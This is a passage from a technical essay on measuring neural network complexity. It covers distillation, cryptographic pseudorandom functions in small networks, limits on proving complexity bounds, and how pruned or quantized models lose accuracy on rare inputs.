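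With 784 inputs, ten teacher units and 1,000 student units, the bound is 8,851, although the student has 786,001 weights and biases. Doubling the student's width adds 1,000 to the bound and 786,000 to the number of weights and biases. Most of the extra units are idle. Comparisons between students should therefore use code length after compression rather than raw size.

How closely a student matches its teacher also depends on the inputs used for distillation. A teacher usually classifies its own training images correctly, so a student can match it on those images by learning the true labels. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half. Students distilled on the other half agreed with the teacher more on test images, but were less accurate, than students distilled on the teacher's half. Students distilled on both halves combined the advantages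 of each.

Adding more varied inputs to the transfer set makes it harder for a student to match its teacher. In the table above, ResNet-56 students agreed with their teachers on 95 per cent of one transfer set and only 60 per cent of another, which raises the number of bits needed to correct their disagreements almost sixfold for the same architecture. Yet the students trained on the harder images agreed with their teachers on more test images than some students with better agreement in training. Counting correction bits on the transfer set can therefore rank two students in the wrong order for the inputs of interest, so ε should be measured on fresh inputs of that kind.

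## Cryptographic proofs that simple functions can look complex

A student network may fail to match its teacher because the student is too small, its training is poor, or the function is complex. It may also fail because the function is simple but looks random. Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, some functions with short programs produce outputs that no practical method can tell from coin flips, and small networks can compute these functions. Compression and distillation then give complexity bounds near the maximum, although the true complexity is tiny.

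### One-way functions, generators and pseudorandom functions

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The algorithm may make random choices. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) uses the standard definition, in which every efficient algorithm, given f(x) for a random n-bit x, has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could recover them efficiently, but other candidates rely on lattice problems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum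 method. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Any efficient test must accept its outputs and truly random strings at rates that differ only negligibly. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

A pseudorandom function family contains one function F_s for each key s. Anyone with the key can compute F_s quickly. An observer without it may ask for the values of F_s at any inputs, but cannot efficiently tell whether the answers come from F_s or from a table of coin flips. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, describe how to build such a family from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input. The construction applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the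 result if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half and chooses again using the next bit, continuing until every input bit has been used. A 128-bit input takes 128 applications, while the tree of all possible results has 2¹²⁸ leaves. Since one-way functions are enough to build these generators, they are also enough to build pseudorandom functions.

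### Weights from a 256-bit seed

The adding network's 227,000 weights take up 7.3 million bits. Suppose we keep its architecture, store the weights as fixed-point numbers, and fill the weight file with the output of the ChaCha20 cipher, started from a 256-bit seed. A plain Python program that generates this file takes perhaps 10,000 bits, about 700 times fewer than the file itself. By the one-way bound, the function that these weights compute is also simple.

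No efficient compressor will find this description, except for a tiny fraction of seeds. By the Kraft inequality, a lossless code shortens at most one in 1,024 random strings by ten bits or more. If an efficient compressor shortened 1 per cent of the generated files by that much, anyone could test a file by checking its compressed length, and the test would accept generated files about ten times as often as random ones. This contradicts the definition of a generator. The argument holds even if the compressor's decoder is very slow.

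The short description runs quickly, so the file's time-bounded complexity is also low. Only the search for the seed is slow. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

Generators for simulations often don't meet this standard. Anyone can compute the whole internal state of the Mersenne Twister, a common one, from 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs, so a compressor written for it could reduce a long output to about 20,000 bits plus a program. The argument therefore applies to the seed of a training run only if the software uses a cryptographic generator.

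### Small networks that compute pseudorandom functions

A network's behaviour can look random as well as its weight file. Naor and Reingold's function takes an input of n bits, x₁ to xₙ, and computes

f(x) = g^(a₀ × the product of all aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) modulo P

where P is a large prime and the numbers a₀ to aₙ belong to the key. Powers of g repeat after Q steps, for another large prime Q, so the exponent matters only modulo Q. For a toy version, let P = 23, Q = 11 and g = 2, with a₀ to a₃ equal to 3, 5, 7 and 4. The input 101 gives the exponent 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11, so the output is 2⁵ = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The input 111 gives the exponent 420, which is 2 modulo 11, and the output 4.

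With large primes, these outputs are pseudorandom under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm given g, gᵃ and gᵇ can distinguish gᵃᵇ from gᶜ for a random c. A further hashing step turns the outputs into uniform-looking bits. For 128-bit inputs and 256-bit exponents, the numbers a₀ to a₁₂₈ take 33,024 bits, and a generator can produce all of them from a 256-bit seed, whereas a table of the function would have 2¹²⁸ entries.

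Neural networks can compute this function because it has shallow circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. If s inputs are 1, two ReLU units reproduce the gate:

max(0, s − k + 1) − max(0, s − k)

Naor and Reingold show that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can evaluate their function for inputs of any length, if the powers g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on are precomputed. The number of gates grows polynomially with the input length. Krause and Lucks later reduced the number of layers to four. Two layers are too few for any pseudorandom function, and nobody knows whether three are enough. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota et al., 2022) translates such circuits into ReLU networks layer by layer, so four hidden layers are enough to compute a pseudorandom function.

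The shallow circuits are enormous in practice, but deeper ones can be small. The AES cipher, which cryptographers treat as pseudorandom, takes tens of thousands of logic gates, so a network of a few hundred thousand weights could compute it.

Suppose a researcher records one output bit of such a network for each of a million random inputs. Given the inputs, these million bits can be reproduced from the cipher's program and key, which together take up perhaps 10,000 bits. But by the same argument as for the weight file, an efficient compressor without the key can almost never shorten the million bits by even ten.

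Distillation fails for a similar reason, which Leslie Valiant pointed out in 1984. Suppose a student agreed with the network on 51 per cent of 100,000 new inputs. A student trained on a truly random table would agree with it on 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The difference is more than six standard deviations, so training a student would efficiently distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random table, which pseudorandomness rules out. At 50 per cent agreement, correcting the student's errors takes one bit per input, as many as storing the answers themselves. Choosing the training inputs cleverly or using a larger student does not help, as long as training remains practical.

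Chen and colleagues extend this result to networks with real-valued inputs. Their network treats each positive input as a 1 and each negative input as a 0, and subtracts a penalty when an input is too close to zero to classify. These steps add two hidden layers, for a total of six under the Diffie-Hellman assumption. No efficient learner can then get the average squared error below 1/16 on inputs drawn from a bell curve, even if it can query the network at any input. An efficient algorithm can, however, use queries to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer.

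Some learners fail even on functions that are not pseudorandom. Noisy versions of gradient descent, for example, use only averages over the data, each with a small error. If the averages are accurate to 0.001, such a learner needs on the order of 10²⁴ averages to learn an unknown parity of 100 bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the parity from little more than 100 examples. A failure of gradient descent is therefore weaker evidence that a function is complex than a failure of every efficient method would be.

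All these results concern observers who see only inputs and outputs. Cryptographic work also shows that someone can hide structure in a network's weights so well that no efficient algorithm can find it by inspecting them.

### The difficulty of computing time-bounded complexity

The arguments so far assume that one-way functions exist. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the n-bit string x within t(n) steps. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that there is a polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm, for all large enough n, gives the wrong answer on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The theorem holds for every polynomial t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

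The hardness of Kᵗ can be used to build a one-way function. The construction starts with a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Someone who could reverse this function could compute Kᵗ(z) by looking for an input that gives (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ that works is Kᵗ(z). Random programs print some strings more often than others, but no string is rarer than in a uniform draw by more than a factor proportional to n. A method that nearly always reverses the function therefore also works for most random strings. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function is at least somewhat hard to reverse, and a standard technique turns it into a one-way function.

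In the other direction, a generator's outputs have a low Kᵗ, because a program containing the generator's code and the seed can print them, while nearly all random strings have a Kᵗ close to their length. An algorithm that computes Kᵗ could therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. However, an algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on every output of the generator, because the outputs are rare. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits and preserves most of the seed's randomness. If it turns a 1,000-bit seed into a 1,020-bit string, its outputs can make up about one in a million of all 1,020-bit strings. An algorithm that errs on only one string in a billion cannot then be wrong on every output.

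For nearly all strings of length n, n is a good estimate of Kᵗ. If one-way functions exist, doing even slightly better than always guessing n is hard. The difficulty is in recognizing the rare strings that have short programs, which are the ones that matter to someone who suspects that a weight file encodes a simple function.

A related theorem covers ordinary K and distributions other than the uniform one, which matters because weight files are not uniformly random strings. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when almost-optimal compression is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample. A training script with a random seed is such a program. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient compressor could, roughly speaking, compress a typical weight file from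 any such script to nearly its true complexity. If they do exist, some distributions are hard to compress this well, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces one of them.

Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, study the conditional version of the problem, in which the program also receives auxiliary information. For a weight file, this could be the architecture. Deciding whether a string has conditional time-bounded complexity below a given number is NP-complete, and it is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist.

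A time limit also affects how a network's K(θ) divides into bits for its table and bits that pick out θ given the table. This division relies on symmetry of information. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof that this property fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, let f be a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, and let y = f(x) for a random x. A program can print x and compute y, so the pair takes about n bits, and y alone also takes about n bits. But a fast program that receives y still needs more than a logarithmic number of extra bits to find x, because otherwise one could reverse f quickly by trying every short hint. The bits for y plus the extra bits for x therefore add up to noticeably more than the bits for the pair.

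### Lower bounds that nobody can prove

With unlimited computing time, one could find the seed behind a pseudorandom weight file, but still could not prove a large lower bound on K for a particular file. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms has a limit L such that it cannot prove K(x) > L for any specific string x.

The proof resembles the argument that K is uncomputable. A program can go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > L for some specific x, and print that x. The program contains a proof checker, the axioms and the number L. Suppose these take 100,000 bits for standard set theory, and L is 100,100. If set theory had such a proof, the program would print x, so K(x) would be at most 100,000. This bound would also be provable in set theory, because a proof can list each step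 of the program's run, so set theory would contain a contradiction.

So under these assumptions, nobody can prove in set theory that the adding network's 7.3-million-bit file has a complexity above 100,100 bits, even though nearly all files of that length do. The same limit on proof applies to K(f) for any particular function.

The limit does not apply to statements about a random process. Earlier results, such as the lower bound for networks that fit random labels, hold with 99.9 per cent probability over the choice of labels but prove nothing about any single list. In principle, the limit does not apply to time-bounded complexity either, since a proof can record the results of running every shorter program for t steps, but such a proof would be exponentially long. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of computing time-bounded lengths from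 limits on proofs about randomness, and notes that a quantitative connection between them is missing.

These limits weaken an argument in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026). The paper proves that a system's average log loss plus the length of a completely faithful explanation of it can't be much smaller than the average conditional complexity of correct outputs given inputs. It suggests that this complexity is high for natural language, because text generation did not work well before large models. But if the outputs came from a pseudorandom function, the inequality would allow a short explanation that nobody could find from examples. The failure of small models is therefore weak evidence for high complexity. Suzuki and Wang accept that numerical computation cannot confirm their hypothesis, and their theorem sets no limit on computation time.

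### Designed networks and trained ones

The pseudorandom networks above were constructed deliberately, by writing a key into the weights or filling the weight file with a generator's output. It is an open question whether training on natural data also produces networks whose simplicity is this hard to detect.

One reason for doubt is that training is itself an efficient algorithm, so by Valiant's argument gradient descent can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Any function a network has learned to predict from such examples is therefore not pseudorandom to others with similar examples, and a prequential code can compress it. A network could still learn a cipher in another way, for instance from text that explains the algorithm and contains the key.

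The argument covers only the network's correct predictions. The network's mistakes and its answers to inputs unlike those in training also depend on the random initial weights, and no theorem guarantees that a student can learn them. Nor does learning a function from examples produce a short program for it.

There is also evidence that networks can be hard to learn without being carefully designed. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that, under a hardness assumption, most two-layer networks are hard to learn when their first-layer weights come from a natural distribution, such as a bell curve, and their second-layer weights are all 1. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) extends cryptographic hardness to inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as natural data may do. These results bring the theory closer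 to practice, but they concern networks with random or specially chosen weights, not trained ones. The networks in Chen and colleagues' proofs also grow with the number of inputs. An efficient algorithm can learn ReLU networks of any depth from bell-curve inputs if the networks have a fixed size and no biases.

Inspecting trained networks can't settle the question by itself. Finding a short program in a network shows that its simplicity was detectable, but failing to find one doesn't show that the function is complex. The function could instead be pseudorandom, and no efficient test of inputs and outputs can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random table.

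## How the description length depends on which inputs count

Even if we could find the shortest program for any function f, we would first have to decide which inputs it must get right. We could require it to reproduce f on every possible input, on every input that occurs, or on all but a fraction ε of likely inputs. The shortest programs meeting these three requirements can differ enormously in length.

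### A function of ten bits

Let f be a function that takes a whole number x from 0 to 1,023 and returns 0 or 1. Suppose that only the numbers 0 to 31 ever occur as inputs. On those, f returns the remainder when x is divided by 2, and its outputs on the other 992 numbers were set by coin flips. The Python line `def f(x):return x%2` takes 152 bits and is correct on every input that occurs. A full description of f must also include the results of the 992 coin flips, and fewer than one in a thousand lists of 992 flips have a description shorter than 982 bits.

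Now suppose that coin flips decided all 1,024 answers, but the receiver may get 1 per cent wrong. The sender could leave out 20 answers and let the receiver guess them, which saves 20 bits and causes about ten errors. A Hamming code, better known for correcting transmission errors, saves 56 bits. It is a list of 2¹²⁰ strings of 127 bits, chosen so that every 127-bit string differs from one of them in at most one place. The sender cuts the table of answers into eight blocks of 127 bits, with eight bits left over. For each block, the sender transmits the 120-bit number of the nearest string on the list, then adds the eight leftover bits unchanged. The message takes 968 bits, and at most eight answers are wrong.

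Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the limit for any such code. For n coin flips and a tolerated error rate ε, the shortest possible message takes about

n × (1 − H(ε)) bits

where H is the binary entropy, as in the formula for a student's disagreements with its teacher. With n = 1,024 and ε = 0.01, this is about 941 bits. The limit comes from counting. One message can stand for every table within ten errors of it, and there are about 2⁷⁸ of those, so 2^1,024 tables need at least 2^946 messages. (The formula is exact only for very long tables.) A tolerance of 1 per cent therefore shortens the description of a random function by only 8 per cent.

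The tolerance matters far more when some inputs are rare. If the function that follows the rule up to 31 occasionally receives larger numbers, all equally likely, the rule gets about half of those larger numbers wrong. The table shows how many bits the sender must add to the rule to keep the overall error at 1 per cent.

| Probability of an input above 31 | Error allowed on those inputs | Extra bits |
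|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0 |
| 4% | 25% | 187 |
| 10% | 10% | 527 |
| 96.9% (all 1,024 inputs equally likely) | 1.03% | 910 |

The function is the same in every row, so its approximate description length depends on the input distribution and ε as well as on the function.

### What a loss tolerance leaves free

Researchers who prune or quantize a network keep the result if its loss or accuracy on a chosen data set stays close to the original's. The local learning coefficient and the tolerance that Urdshals and colleagues set for rounding also depend on the average loss over the data. Inputs with zero probability do not affect that average, so a network with a short code or a low coefficient can behave in any way on those inputs.

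A small rise in average loss can also come from a large rise on a few tokens. Suppose the average loss of a language model rises by 0.01 nats, the cutoff that Scherlis and Belrose usually used for divergence. The model may be slightly worse on every token, or it may be unchanged on 999 tokens in every thousand and 10 nats worse on the remaining one, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 22,000.

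### Compressed networks on rare and corrupted inputs

In an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that pruning image networks does most of its damage on a small share of images. They trained groups of 30 networks on ImageNet at several levels of pruning and compared each group's most common answer for each image. Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent, but it changed the most common answer on 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. Restoring the unpruned networks' answers would take about 1.5 bits per test image. Most of the affected images were hard. Unpruned networks classified only about 40 per cent of a sample of them correctly, and human reviewers found wrong labels and easily confused classes more often among them than among other images.

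The gap was wider on corrupted images. The heavily pruned networks were 40 per cent less accurate than the unpruned ones on images with shot noise, a grainy distortion, but only 8 per cent less accurate on images with altered brightness.

Part of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with compression. Rounding the weights from 32 to 16 bits should change almost no answers, and it left the average accuracy at 76.65 per cent. Yet Hooker and colleagues counted 2,019 images for which the answer changed. The pruned networks were also trained separately from the unpruned ones, so they are not compressed copies of them.

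Rare words provide a similar test for language models. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 quantized models with 0.35 billion to 14 billion weights, in the file format that most people use to run models on their own computers. For each of 429 rare English words, they asked every model to write sentences using the word and to define it. They scored the definitions against a list of synonyms and, as a check, had two other language models judge all 98,409 definitions.

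At about 2.6 bits per weight (slightly more for the smallest model), all eight models with fewer than two billion weights gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions of rare words than at full or nearly full precision. Most of them could still put the words into sentences. One model with a billion weights suggested that "dirge" might be a misspelling of "dire", but also wrote a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. Larger models mostly kept their definitions, apart from one that lost 43 per cent and three files that failed almost completely at both defining the words and putting them into sentences. The difficulty of defining words did not by itself explain the losses. At three bits, the smallest model lost 47 per cent of its definitions of rare words but only 3 per cent in a control with 100 common words, a change small enough to be chance.

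The average loss did not reflect this difference. Rounding increased the perplexity (e to the power of the average loss) by 47.6 per cent in the model with a billion weights and by 44.7 per cent in a model with 7.6 billion. These increases correspond to 0.39 and 0.37 nats of average loss, so both are within the tolerance of 0.5 nats that Urdshals and colleagues used for the Pythia models. But the smaller model lost 43.6 per cent of its correct definitions, while the larger one lost 3.6 per cent.

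Compression does not always harm performance on rare inputs most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) tested compressed models on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Under mild compression, the models remained more accurate on well-known subjects but lost a larger share of their original accuracy on them. Singh and colleagues see no conflict between a result of this kind and their own findings, because it concerns the popularity of facts rather than the frequency of words, and comes from models of 8 to 9 billion weights. In their own tests, models in that size range also retained their performance on rare words.

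The kind of question also matters, and pruning generally does more damage than quantization:

- *UniComp* (2026) found that a pruned model with 8 billion weights kept 84 per cent of its score on knowledge tests, which were mostly multiple-choice, but only 40 per cent of its score on reasoning. Quantized models kept over 97 per cent on knowledge.
- *ACE-Compression* (2026) likewise found that scores on broad exams held up better than many finer-grained measures, and that sparse models deteriorated more than quantized ones.
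- *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark, LLM-KICK, on which some pruned models lost over 97 per cent of their accuracy on open factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

A model's score can stay the same while its function changes. Singh and colleagues cite a study of social bias in 50 quantized models, in which up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased without changing the overall score. If each question has two possible answers, correcting that many switches takes 0.74 bits per question, which is not much less than the one bit needed to list each answer directly.

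### Labels given the inputs, and excess description length

The conditional description length K(labels | inputs) counts only the bits that the labels add for a receiver who already has the inputs. As with random labels, a program can print the labels by running a function f that gets them all right, so

K(labels | inputs) ≤ K(f) + c

The labels of some inputs can have a short description even when the whole function does not. In the ten-bit example, the labels of the numbers 0 to 31 take about 150 bits, while f as a whole takes about a thousand. The description can also be short because the inputs contain a clue to the labels. If every photograph had the name of its class printed in a corner, the labels would have a very short description, but a function that relies on the printed name would be useless for photographs without it.

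Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, bring in new inputs by combining a prequential code with a test set. Their excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = L_preq − n × L_test

where L_preq is the length of the prequential code for n training labels and L_test is the final model's average loss on fresh examples from the same distribution. EDL is thus the area between the learning curve and its final level. The regret that Yang and colleagues measured subtracts the training loss instead, so for the same run

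regret = EDL + n × (L_test − L_train)

The last term is n times the generalization gap. Yang and colleagues object that EDL depends on a test set, so it does not measure a model's complexity from the training data alone.

With random labels, EDL can be far from the complexity of the function a network learns. The prequential code for 60,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 199,000 bits if the network spreads its early guesses evenly. If the network then memorizes the labels, its regret is also about 199,000 bits, which matches the complexity of its function given the images. But no network can encode new random labels in fewer than 3.32 bits each on average, so the expected EDL is at most about zero. Donoway and colleagues get exactly zero by assuming that the test loss stays at this minimum.

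That assumption is generous to a network that has memorized its labels, since such a network may guess confidently on new images. If it gave one class a probability of 91 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent, its test loss would be about 6 bits per label and its EDL about −160,000 bits, but no code can have a negative length. Donoway and colleagues guarantee that the EDL is non-negative on average only when no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data.

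EDL also gives little weight to rare inputs. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs improves the expected loss by only πΔ bits per example, so saving 5 bits on one input in 10,000 improves it by 0.0005 bits. A network could therefore learn, or lose, the meanings of many rare words with almost no effect on its EDL. They designed EDL to estimate how much a model gains from further training on a particular task, and so whether it already had the ability, and it suits that purpose.

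### The training distribution or a broader one

One argument for using the training distribution is that the compression bounds on test error apply to inputs drawn from it. The network may give strange answers on other inputs, but these do not affect the guarantee, so the description can leave them out. Many of them, such as the adding network's scores for "= 7 =", are also accidental results of the random initial weights. The set of all possible inputs is not a neutral alternative, because nearly all of the 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels look like static. A description that weighted them equally would mostly cover how the network responds to noise.

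The argument for a broader distribution is that people use networks on inputs unlike the training data, where two short rules with the same guarantee can behave very differently. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If training covers every string of up to four symbols, the rule "accept only 01 and 0011" is right on all of them and can be shorter than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects every longer string of this form. More examples from the same range would not expose the mistake, and a preference for short descriptions can favour the wrong rule.

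They also tested this with six-layer transformers that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. One network could read all the working written so far, while the other could read only the current subproblem. Both were trained on the same expressions, whose working took up to 595 tokens.

| Length of the working, relative to the training limit | Only the subproblem visible | All working visible |
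|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | at least 99.6% | at least 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Within the training range, the two networks disagree on at most 0.8 per cent of final answers, so a short program that matches one also matches the other on nearly all inputs. On inputs 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, they disagree on at least 74.8 per cent. A description that must hold at those lengths therefore has to distinguish two functions that are almost identical on the training distribution.

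The choice of input distribution should depend on the claim being made. The training distribution is right for a claim about test error on more data from the same source. For a claim that a network has learned to add, count or define words, the distribution has to include the unusual cases where a shortcut would give a different answer from the rule.

A researcher can test a broader claim with the same compressed network. Its length stays the same and only the disagreement rate ε changes, so the researcher can report one length with several values of ε. In Singh and colleagues' model with a billion weights, compression turned 179 of the 429 definitions from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. So at least 200 of the definitions (47 per cent) changed, even if the average change on ordinary text was small. The researcher should choose the broader set of inputs before compressing the network,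 because afterwards it would be easy to pick inputs on which the two versions agree.
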